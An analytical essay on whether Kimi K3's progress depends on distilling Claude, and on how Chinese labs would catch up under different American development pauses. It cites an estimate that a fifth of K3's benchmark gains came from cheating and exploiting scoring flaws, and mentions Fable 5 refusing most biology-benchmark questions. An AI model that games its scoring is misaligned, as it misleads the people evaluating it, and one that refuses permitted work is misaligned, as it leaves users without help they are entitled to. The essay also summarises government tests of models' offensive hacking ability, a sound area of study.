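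There are good signs that K3 learned something from Claude. One user found that it called itself Claude about one time in ten, and *Being Second Best In the AGI Race Just Got Way Cheaper* (ignacyr, 2026) puts the rate at 15 per cent. A model can pick up a name in several ways, but some of the resemblances go beyond the name. According to thezvi, K3 tends to end its reasoning by deciding how to format the answer, as Claude does. The researcher Jan Betley asked K3 how likely the AI bubble was to burst. Like Claude, it gave lower odds when the question was about investing in Anthropic.

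None of this shows that Fable 5 was the teacher. K3 could have picked up the same habits from earlier Claude models, and its training data reportedly ends in early 2026, months before Fable 5 came out. Moonshot could still have added some of Fable 5's answers late in post-training.

K3's base model also seems further behind than the finished product. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, puts the quality of its pretraining about eight months behind the frontier. thezvi thinks its post-training is closer, partly because of distillation. This gap is consistent with reliance on frontier models' outputs, since worked answers mainly help after pretraining. But a chip shortage would produce a similar gap, because pretraining a very large model takes a lot of compute in one run.

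### Where K3 is close to the frontier

K3's results vary widely between fields, which allows a test of whether it does best where Claude's answers are easiest to collect.

| Field and test | Kimi K3 | Leading American models | Could a lab easily collect Claude's answers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web design (Arena) | First place | Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol ranked lower | Yes |
| Office work with many files (AA-Briefcase) | 1543 | 1574 (Fable 5) | Yes |
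| Advanced mathematics (FrontierMath) | Below GPT-5.2 Pro, a seven-month-old model | Well ahead | Yes |
| Computational biology (GeneBench-Pro) | Above Claude Opus and GPT-5.5 | Fable 5 refused most questions | Not from Fable 5 |
| Writing software exploits (ExploitBench) | 32% | 76% | No |

On Artificial Analysis's office-work test, K3 scored 727 points more than Kimi K2.6. The tasks are private, so Moonshot could not have trained on them. The scores are Elo ratings, as in chess, so with a 31-point lead, Fable 5 would win about 54 per cent of direct comparisons. But K3 took nearly an hour per task and cost more to run than Claude Opus 4.8.

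The widest gap is in hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), from the British and American government testing institutes, describes a test in which models tried to exploit 41 real flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The most serious outcome is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker take over the target. The best American models achieved this for 20 of the flaws on average, while Kimi K3 achieved it for none.

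In a second test, the models tried to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for Zhipu's GLM-5.2. It completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the two strongest American models did so six and seven times.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation explains the model's weakness at hacking. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a dataset of Claude's answers would contain few good examples. The institutes switched off such safeguards on the American models before testing them, so they measured skills that no distiller could have copied from the public versions.

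That explanation is reasonable, but other results in the table do not fit it. Anyone can ask Claude a mathematics question, yet K3 did poorly on FrontierMath. According to Lambert, American labs are also far ahead on the physics benchmark CritPt, although physics questions are no harder to send to a model. In biology, Fable 5 refused most of the questions, yet K3 beat two other strong American models. K3 could have learned from those two models if they answered biology questions, so the biology result is weaker evidence than the mathematics one.

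The difficulty of the tasks explains the pattern at least as well. FrontierMath, CritPt and full software exploits all require long chains of reasoning in which one mistake can ruin the result. Providers hide this raw reasoning, and training a model to produce it through reinforcement learning takes a lot of compute. thezvi notes a similar pattern in earlier British tests, where open-weight models were closest to the frontier on short hacking tasks and further behind on long ones.

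The lag in hacking has also been shrinking. The British institute put open-weight models four to seven months behind closed ones this year, down from six to ten at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder. Clark (2026) also reports in *Import AI 465* that the gap narrowed. Followers have been catching up even though Claude is a poor source of hacking examples. They may have gained these skills mainly by getting better at ordinary programming, which they can practise on their own or learn from Claude.

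### Leech's estimate

Shortly after K3's release, the independent researcher Gavin Leech guessed how much each cause had contributed to its "outsized benchmark gains", meaning the part of its results that looked surprisingly good, not its overall ability. thezvi reproduces his figures.

| Source of the surprising gains | Share |
|---|---|
| Training aimed at benchmarks | 25% |
| Training aimed at common uses, with shallow generalisation | 20% |
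| Cheating and exploiting flaws in the scoring | 20% |
| Distillation from Claude | 15% |
| Real gains in general ability | 10% |
| Inventions that American labs did not already have | 10% |

Of the 15 points for distillation, only 3 come from imitating Claude's answers, while 5 come from Moonshot's own synthetic data that frontier models graded and 7 from having frontier models choose the best of several answers. Leech therefore agrees with Thompson rather than Lambert on the value of frontier models as graders.

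K3's ECI score was 4 points higher than Kimi K2.6's. If distillation supplied 15 per cent of that gain, it added 0.6 points, or about two weeks of progress at 14 points a year. This is a rough illustration, since Leech's shares were not meant for this calculation and Kimi K2.6 may itself have benefited from distillation. Distillation could also account for a small share of K3's surprising gains but a larger share of everything Moonshot has learned since 2024.

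Leech's percentages are guesses, published without a method for checking them. In *America First*, mtslive uses them to argue that slower American progress would probably slow Chinese labs too, but calls this speculation. Leech attributes 65 per cent of the surprising gains to benchmark-focused training, shallow generalisation and cheating, none of which requires training on an American model's outputs.

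tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, propose a broader division, between what Chinese labs achieve with their own compute, talent and data and what they derive from the United States, which includes smuggled chips as well as distillation. Officials have raised both in K3's case. Besides accusing Moonshot of distilling Fable 5, Michael Kratsios alleged that it had access to Nvidia's GB300 chips, which the United States does not allow China to buy. If he is right on both counts, K3's quality cannot show which helped more.

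### Hidden reasoning traces

Restrictions on access could test dependence on distillation more directly. If a lab lost access to its teacher model and nothing else changed, any slowdown would measure how much the teacher had contributed. American companies have imposed several restrictions since 2024, but none has come close to meeting these conditions.

OpenAI hid o1's reasoning traces from its release in September 2024, yet DeepSeek released R1 only four months later. If Chinese labs had needed a frontier model's traces to build a reasoning model, R1 should have taken much longer.

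OpenAI alleges that DeepSeek obtained o1's reasoning traces anyway, but R1-Zero and Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1 suggest that a lab does not need them. This is the best evidence from any restriction that followers can do without the restricted material. However, it covers only one method, and OpenAI had already made the general idea public by announcing that it trained o1 with reinforcement learning.

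Later decisions to hide traces, such as Google's, are much less informative because by then anyone could download R1 and collect as many traces as they liked.

### Anthropic's ban on Chinese-owned companies

Anthropic had never sold Claude in China, but Chinese companies could use it through subsidiaries elsewhere. In September 2025, Anthropic barred companies majority-owned by Chinese firms, wherever those companies are based.

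The slowdown in Chinese progress in late 2025 is weak evidence that the ban had an effect. The best Chinese ECI score rose by less than a point between July and December, and the lag grew from about three months to more than seven. However, the flat period began before the ban, and models released that autumn had probably finished much of their training by September. Progress then recovered while the ban was still in force.

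Artificial Analysis's index shows the opposite trend over the same months. scaling01 found that Chinese labs had been improving faster than American ones on this index since August to October 2025, and wondered whether this marked the start of large-scale distillation. The post also lists more ordinary explanations: catching up is easier than leading, the index uses well-known tests that labs can train for, and the comparison covers the two Chinese labs that happened to improve fastest.

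The ban also failed to keep Chinese labs from using Claude. In February and June 2026, Anthropic accused them of conducting millions of exchanges through fraudulent accounts, most or all of them after the ban. GPT and Gemini also remained available through resellers. The ban probably only made Claude more expensive and less convenient to use, so the recovery in early 2026 is weak evidence of how Chinese labs would fare without Claude.

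### The limited release of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview much more tightly. It announced the model on 7 April 2026 but gave access only to selected organisations because the model was skilled at hacking. Chinese labs could not simply open accounts and query it.

scaling01 estimates the model's ECI score at 161. Kimi K3 was still more than 5 points short of that three months later. Projecting the Chinese trend forward, scaling01 expected a Chinese model to reach 161 in March 2027, or 11 months after Mythos Preview. Moonshot's own trend gave an earlier date, late December 2026. Both delays are longer than the six months by which Chinese models trailed on the fitted trends.

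This could mean followers take longer to match a model they cannot query. But Mythos Preview was well above the American trend, so followers would have taken longer than usual to match it whether or not they could query it. It may also be much larger than K3. scaling01 mentions a rumour that it has 10 trillion parameters, compared with K3's 2.8 trillion. A lab short of chips would struggle to train a model of that size even with unlimited access to Mythos.

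For most skills the restriction lasted only nine weeks, because in June Anthropic publicly released Fable 5, which scores about as high as scaling01's estimate for Mythos Preview. Hacking is the one field where the restriction has lasted, since Anthropic still blocks advanced hacking requests. K3 did not achieve full control with any of the 41 flaws, which is consistent with the restriction having an effect, but K3 was also behind in mathematics, where no such restriction exists.

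Limited releases also hide part of the gap. Anthropic's employees began using a version of Mythos Preview on 24 February, six weeks before the company announced it. A follower lab can distil only the models it can access. If it depends on their outputs, it should stay a steady distance behind the best public models and fall further behind the best private ones whenever American labs hold a model back. Testing this would take a list of unreleased models and their scores, which the labs do not publish.

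### The crackdown of autumn 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI tightened their defences against distillation again in the second half of 2026, and this time there are reports of delays. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) said in late November that flagship models at Zhipu and DeepSeek were stalling, and that Zhipu's GLM-5.5 was late. It attributed the delays to both the US labs' blocks and Washington's new limits on Chinese use of foreign data centres.

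The two restrictions came so close together that the delays cannot show how much either mattered. Moonshot is more worried about chips. It expects the usual six months between its major releases to stretch to 12 or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). As noted earlier, DeepSeek's researchers reportedly expected a longer lag if they lost distillation. These are forecasts of different things, but they suggest that the labs expect both losses to slow them down.

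The crackdown has not cut off access to every frontier model. Many Chinese developers have switched to distilling Google's newest Gemini models, according to The Information's *Google’s Gemini Becomes Hottest Distillation Target in China After Rivals Crack Down*. Their rush to switch shows they still find frontier outputs valuable, even though strong open-weight models are free. It also means the delays show, at most, how much moving from Claude and GPT to Gemini slowed them down.

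The sudden widening of the gap on Artificial Analysis's index is also not good evidence that the crackdown worked. Most of the latest change came from new American models, and a month is too short for the loss of access to American models' outputs to show up fully in finished Chinese models. American labs are also increasingly using their own models to speed up research, which has nothing to do with keeping followers out. Huxiu reports that the share of Anthropic's research and development led by Claude has risen from under 1 per cent to 26 per cent.

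## How fast a follower would advance behind a paused frontier

In September 2026 the leaders of several American AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, called for slower development at the frontier so that safety work could catch up. The worry is that a slowdown would also let Chinese labs catch up with American ones. tilmanr and Schaeffer argue that the important question is therefore how large the gap would be if American labs slowed down, rather than how large it is now.

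One common argument is that the United States cannot slow down alone because China would overtake it. Another is that Chinese labs progress by copying American models, and mtslive points out that the same people sometimes make both arguments. The two conflict because, if Chinese labs do progress by copying, slowing the American models would slow the Chinese ones too, without any treaty.

### Three kinds of pause

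The companies have not settled what a slower pace would mean. According to Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, it could mean limiting what new models can do, limiting the compute that goes into them, or changing how a company divides its resources between developing new models and running existing ones. A follower would care most about which models it could still query, and three cases differ in that respect:

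- In a development freeze, frontier labs stop making stronger models but keep selling the ones they have.
- In a release freeze, they keep making stronger models but use them only internally.
- In a withdrawal, they stop making stronger models and also take the existing ones off the market.

If frontier development were frozen, a follower could at first keep using Claude and GPT as before, but it would gain less and less from their answers as its own model approached their level.

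A release freeze would look the same to a distiller as a pause in development, because a distiller can query only released models, but the leaders' true advantage would keep growing out of public view. Something like this happened on a small scale in early 2026. A forum comment, *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models*, put Kimi K2.6 less than two months behind the best public American models, because it scored 54 on Artificial Analysis's index, while Claude Opus 4.6, released two months earlier, scored 53. But Anthropic had been using Claude Mythos Preview internally since February, and the commenter thought that this alone made the true gap about six months.

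If frontier labs withdrew their models, followers could no longer query them, but they would still have the answers they had saved, the models they had trained on those answers, and the open-weight models already released. They would therefore keep learning from the frontier for a while. A withdrawal would also end the frontier labs' income from the withdrawn models, so it is the least likely of the three.

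All this assumes every frontier lab takes part in the pause. Leicht warns that not all of them support a slower pace. If one lab kept releasing better models, followers could distil those, much as many Chinese developers turned to Gemini when Anthropic and OpenAI tightened their defences.

### What a pause would leave in place

tilmanr and Schaeffer, who separate Chinese labs' homegrown capabilities from those derived from the United States, list five American sources: smuggled chips, distillation, purchased environments for reinforcement learning, espionage and returning staff, and the help that American models give to Chinese researchers. The three kinds of pause would affect these sources differently.

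| What followers get from the United States | Development freeze | Release freeze | Withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to train on | Continue, but get no better | Continue, but get no better | Stop, apart from saved ones |
| Research help from American models | Continues at today's level | Continues at today's level | Stops |
| Smuggled chips | Continue | Continue | Continue |
| Purchased training environments | Continue | Continue | Continue |
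| Secrets, through spies or returning staff | Fewer new ones | More valuable, because the private lead grows | Fewer new ones |

No kind of pause would reduce a Chinese lab to its homegrown capabilities, because the lab would still have smuggled chips and purchased environments. Stopping those would take separate measures, such as stricter export enforcement. tilmanr and Schaeffer think distillation deserves the most attention of the five, because it plausibly has a large influence and is comparatively easy to fix.

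### A simple model of catching up

A small calculation shows how much a follower's dependence would matter. It is only an illustration, because nobody has measured the quantities in it. As in the earlier examples, a follower gains *s* + *kG* ECI points a year: its own pace plus what it learns across a gap of *G* points. If the gap held steady while the frontier climbed *r* points a year, then

$$k = \frac{r-s}{G}$$

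Now the frontier stops. In a development freeze, the follower starts out at its old speed of *r*, slows as the gap narrows, and is down to *s* by the time it reaches the old frontier. The time this takes, in years, is

$$T_{\text{on sale}} = \frac{G}{r-s}\,\ln\frac{r}{s}$$

where ln is the natural logarithm. If all learning from the frontier stops at once, as an extreme version of a withdrawal, the follower has only its own pace from the first day:

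$$T_{\text{withdrawn}} = \frac{G}{s}$$

According to Epoch AI, the frontier has risen about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, and the gap was about 8 points in early 2026. If half of a follower's progress is its own, *s* is 7. The follower would then reach parity in (8 ÷ 7) × ln 2 = 0.79 years, or just under ten months, if the old models stayed on sale. If they were withdrawn, it would take 8 ÷ 7 years, or about 14 months.

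The gap has since grown. The best recent Chinese score is 162, for Kimi K3.1 Pro, released on 23 October, according to a reader's reply to Abu Baker (2026), in *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform*. An American model first passed that score six months earlier. Kimi K3.1 Pro is 12 points behind Claude Fable 5.2, but it was only 7 behind the previous American record of 169, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. The table therefore gives results for gaps of 8 and 12 points.

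| Follower's own pace | 8-point gap, models on sale | 8-point gap, models withdrawn | 12-point gap, models on sale | 12-point gap, models withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points a year | 8 months | 10 months | 11 months | 14 months |
| 7 points a year | 10 months | 14 months | 13 months | 21 months |
| 2 points a year | 16 months | 48 months | 18 months | 72 months |

The last two columns assume that each follower keeps the same *s* and *k* as before. With the models on sale, a 50% larger gap takes less than 50% longer to close, because the follower learns faster when its teacher is further ahead. (If 12 points had always been the steady gap, the times would rise by exactly 50%.) With the models withdrawn, the time grows in proportion to the gap.

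While the old models stay on sale, even a heavily dependent follower catches up fairly soon. A follower that makes a seventh of its progress on its own takes twice as long to close an 8-point gap as one that makes five-sevenths on its own. The difference is larger after they catch up, because neither then has a stronger model to distill and the more independent follower advances five times as fast. Two years after the freeze, it is 13 points above the old frontier, while the dependent one is about 1 point above it.

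This helps resolve the tension that mtslive describes, since both arguments can be partly right. If the frontier froze, even followers that had mostly been copying it would close most of the gap within a year or two, but they would then make little further progress. How much Chinese labs depend on frontier models' outputs therefore matters little when planning a pause of a few months, but a great deal when planning one of several years.

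Abu Baker argues that American labs could slow down for a month without risking their lead, and so could begin before any international agreement. The model's results support this, since the three followers in the table would start 12 points behind and gain between 1.3 and 1.6 points in a month.

It would also be hard to tell when a follower had reached parity. Epoch AI now estimates a 99 per cent chance that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Fable 5.1, but only a 72 per cent chance that it is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5. A Chinese model close to a paused frontier would probably be similarly hard to rank for months.

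### What happens to the private lead

In a release freeze, the follower catches up with the public models as quickly as in a development freeze, but the labs' unreleased models keep pulling further ahead. Take the follower that gains 7 points a year on its own and starts 8 points behind, and suppose the leaders keep gaining 14 points a year in private. After one year, the follower is about 1.5 points above the best public American model and 12.5 points below the best private one. After two years, it is nearly 20 points below the best private model.

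mtslive sees this as a possible attraction of slower releases, because they could slow what the public can use worldwide while preserving the American lead. But this would not be a pause in the sense that most people worried about safety want, since the most capable models would still be improving. It would also leave followers selling the best models on the open market, which would bring them revenue to spend on chips and data.

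Followers would also have reason to steal the private lead. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, an analysis for the research organisation Forethought, Parrack (2026) calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can remove it overnight by distilling models, stealing their weights or copying secret methods. Distillation is the slowest of the three, since the follower still has to train a model on what it collects. Stolen weights would close the whole gap as soon as the follower could run them. Parrack argues that slower development would give American labs time to improve their security, which is not currently on course to stop a determined state.

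### Estimating a follower's own pace

Parrack also gives the most useful published figures for what happens after parity. These figures assume that the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China, which is within the range of recent estimates. The United States divides its compute among more leading labs, so Parrack estimates that a top American lab has about 3.5 times as much as a Chinese counterpart. Extra compute lets a lab run more experiments and more AI researchers at once, but some research steps have to wait for others. Parrack therefore estimates that the American lab would do research only about 1.9 times as fast when both labs have equally capable AI.

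Those two figures are consistent with research speed rising with the square root of compute, since the square root of 3.5 is about 1.9. If that relationship holds, halving the American lab's compute advantage to 1.75 times would still leave it about 1.3 times as fast.

The estimate is especially relevant here because it assumes that both labs have equally capable AI, as they would at parity. If capability rises in step with research speed, a Chinese lab at parity would advance at 1 ÷ 1.9, or 53 per cent, of the American lab's normal pace. If that normal pace is 14 points a year, *s* is about 7.4.

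Two other published views imply rougher values. Anthropic's forecast of a 12-to-24-month lead implied that Chinese labs without American models or restricted chips would advance at a quarter to three quarters of the leaders' pace. Gavin Leech attributed 15 per cent of Kimi K3's surprising gains to distillation. If the same share applied to all of a lab's progress, 85 per cent would be the lab's own.

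| Basis for the estimate | Own pace, points a year | Parity from 8 points behind, models on sale | Parity from 8 points behind, models withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's forecast, slowest case | 3.5 | 13 months | 27 months |
| Parrack's research speeds | 7.4 | 9 months | 13 months |
| Anthropic's forecast, fastest case | 10.5 | 8 months | 9 months |
| Leech's share for distillation | 11.9 | 7 months | 8 months |

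None of these sources measures *s*. Anthropic's forecast includes the loss of chips, so it is probably too low for a lab that loses only its teacher model. Leech was explaining why K3's benchmark results looked unusually good, so 15 per cent may be the wrong share for progress in general. thezvi gives no figure, but also thinks distillation is "nothing close to the whole story" for K3, which favours the upper half of the range. Parrack estimates research speed, but a lab can research quickly and still lack the chips to train a larger model.

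Still, these very different estimates all put parity 7 to 13 months after a development freeze. The estimated pace afterwards varies much more, from 3.5 to nearly 12 points a year.

The growth of a follower's chip supply may matter as much as its size. In the earlier compute model, the leader's effective compute grew tenfold a year, fourfold from more chips and 2.5-fold from better methods. Suppose a tenfold increase is worth 14 ECI points, and the leader improves its methods 1.9 times as fast as a follower at parity. If the follower's chips also grew fourfold a year, it would gain about 11 points a year. If they only doubled, it would gain about 7. The Institute for Progress expects China's total compute to roughly double in 2027, though a single lab's compute could grow faster.

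A long pause would give China more time to make its own chips. The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* predicts that China will make significant numbers of them in the early 2030s if the United States continues to enforce its restrictions poorly, or in the late 2030s if it enforces them strictly and extends them to equipment and components. On either schedule, a Chinese follower that reached parity in 2027 or 2028 would have a limited supply of domestic chips for its first years at parity.

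Forecasts that Chinese labs will soon fall further behind are consistent with this. For instance, Ahmed (2026) warns in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* of a lag of up to nine months, but that lag is behind a frontier that is still moving. A follower that gains 7 points a year after losing its teacher model falls another 7 points behind each year if the frontier climbs 14 points a year, but steadily catches up if the frontier has stopped.

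### Slowing down without stopping

Most current proposals would slow the frontier rather than stop it. Parrack defines pacing as deliberately running frontier research below its maximum speed, for example by limiting the compute labs spend on it, while the labs continue to sell and use AI.

In this model, if the frontier slows to *r′* points a year, its new models remain available, and *r′* is greater than *s*, the gap settles at (*r′* − *s*) ÷ *k*. A leader therefore keeps some lead if it still advances faster than the follower could alone, but if it advances more slowly, the follower eventually passes it. The next table halves the frontier's speed from 14 points a year to 7, starting from the same 8-point gap.

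| Follower's own pace | What happens when the frontier slows to 7 points a year |
|---|---|
| 10 points a year | The follower catches up in 20 months and then pulls ahead |
| 7 points a year | The gap shrinks towards zero, but the follower never passes |
| 2 points a year | The gap settles at about 3 points, or six months of progress at the new pace |

In the last case, the follower's lag in months barely changes, because the follower slows down along with its teacher. mtslive hopes for this outcome, but it happens only if the follower makes very little progress alone, and the published estimates of *s* are all higher than 2.

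Parrack reaches a more optimistic conclusion by looking at compute. Since an American lab has 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart, it could match the Chinese lab's research speed with about 29 per cent of its compute once their models were equal, leaving 71 per cent for safety, security and serving customers. Parrack also suggests an alternative in which the American lab uses twice as much compute for research as the Chinese lab, which would still extend its lead. By the square-root rule, this would make American research about 1.4 times as fast as Chinese research, or about three quarters as fast as it would be if the American lab used all its compute for research.

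That works only if labs can learn how fast their rivals are moving. A lab that aimed to stay just ahead of China would have to estimate Chinese research spending, much of which is secret and some of which pays for smuggled or rented chips. The calculation also assumes that research speed depends only on compute. If Chinese labs were better than American labs at getting results from scarce chips, American labs could not safely slow down as much.

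Parrack adds that the leaders might lose little speed by slowing development. By October, failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release had already set OpenAI back weeks to months. If a steadier pace prevented such setbacks, the frontier could move almost as quickly as before, and followers would gain little ground. This is plausible for a mild slowdown but not for a freeze.

### What the model leaves out

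Followers also learn from the frontier without querying its models. They read papers, hire people who know how American labs work, and copy methods once they learn that these succeed. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that most advances in either country quickly reach the other, through ordinary diffusion or theft. In the model, *s* includes whatever a follower gains this way. In a development freeze, American labs would produce fewer new methods to copy, so *s* would probably fall even for a lab that had never distilled anything, and that lab could slow down.

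Theft could change the starting gap as well as the pace. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, put the leading Chinese lab about six months behind in mid-2026. According to the reply to Abu Baker, China then steals an American model in the scenario, which cuts its lab's lag to two months, but a shortage of compute slows the lab's later progress. The theft therefore removes most of *G* but does little to raise *s*.

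Using frontier models as research tools does not fit neatly into either term. A follower's engineers can still get useful help from Claude when their own model is nearly as good, so the benefit need not shrink with the gap. The benefit would continue in a development freeze but stop in a withdrawal. If a follower's own pace is 7 points a year and American tools account for a fifth of it, withdrawing them would cut that pace to 5.6 points a year, and closing an 8-point gap would take 17 months instead of 14. The loss would be smaller if the follower's own models or other open-weight models could do the same work.

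A follower would also respond to the pause. Beren thinks China could quickly build up an industry of experts who write training data if its labs needed one. Suppose that after a withdrawal a lab gains only 4 points in the first year, while it finds experts and builds its own environments, and 10 points a year after that. It would close an 8-point gap in about 17 months, compared with 24 months if it stayed at 4 points a year. If the organisers announced the pause well in advance, followers could make some of these investments, or save more of the old models' answers, before it began.

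Chinese labs might also raise *s* by having AI do more of their research. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training". Tencent's chief AI scientist has called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better ones, "a very plain idea". A follower near the frontier could get a lot of research help from its own model, but it would need chips to run it. The leaders would have more chips and could use the same approach during a release freeze. RAND describes a wider disagreement over whether imitation and investment will erode an early lead in advanced AI or the leader could make it permanent. The model that uses *s* assumes that a stationary leader's lead erodes, and it cannot describe a leader whose private models improve faster and faster.

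A Chinese model could match a frozen frontier's overall score and still have much to learn from it in particular fields. Kimi K3, for example, led in web design but trailed badly in hacking and advanced mathematics. Because of such gaps, the follower's pace would fall towards *s* more gradually than in the mathematical model.

A follower can also have dangerous abilities without matching the frontier. In a test that Bogaart and colleagues describe, Zhipu's open-weight GLM 5.3 broke into six recent versions of Firefox without human help, for about $1,000 each, by studying security fixes that had not yet reached users. Pausing the frontier would not stop open-weight models from spreading abilities that frontier models already have.

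Finally, China might decide to slow down too. Its foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's call in September as "fearmongering", but Leicht and Singer think its position could change if Chinese companies saw signs of catastrophic risk in their own models. In November *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that an "intelligence explosion" could threaten human survival, though it did not call for a slowdown.
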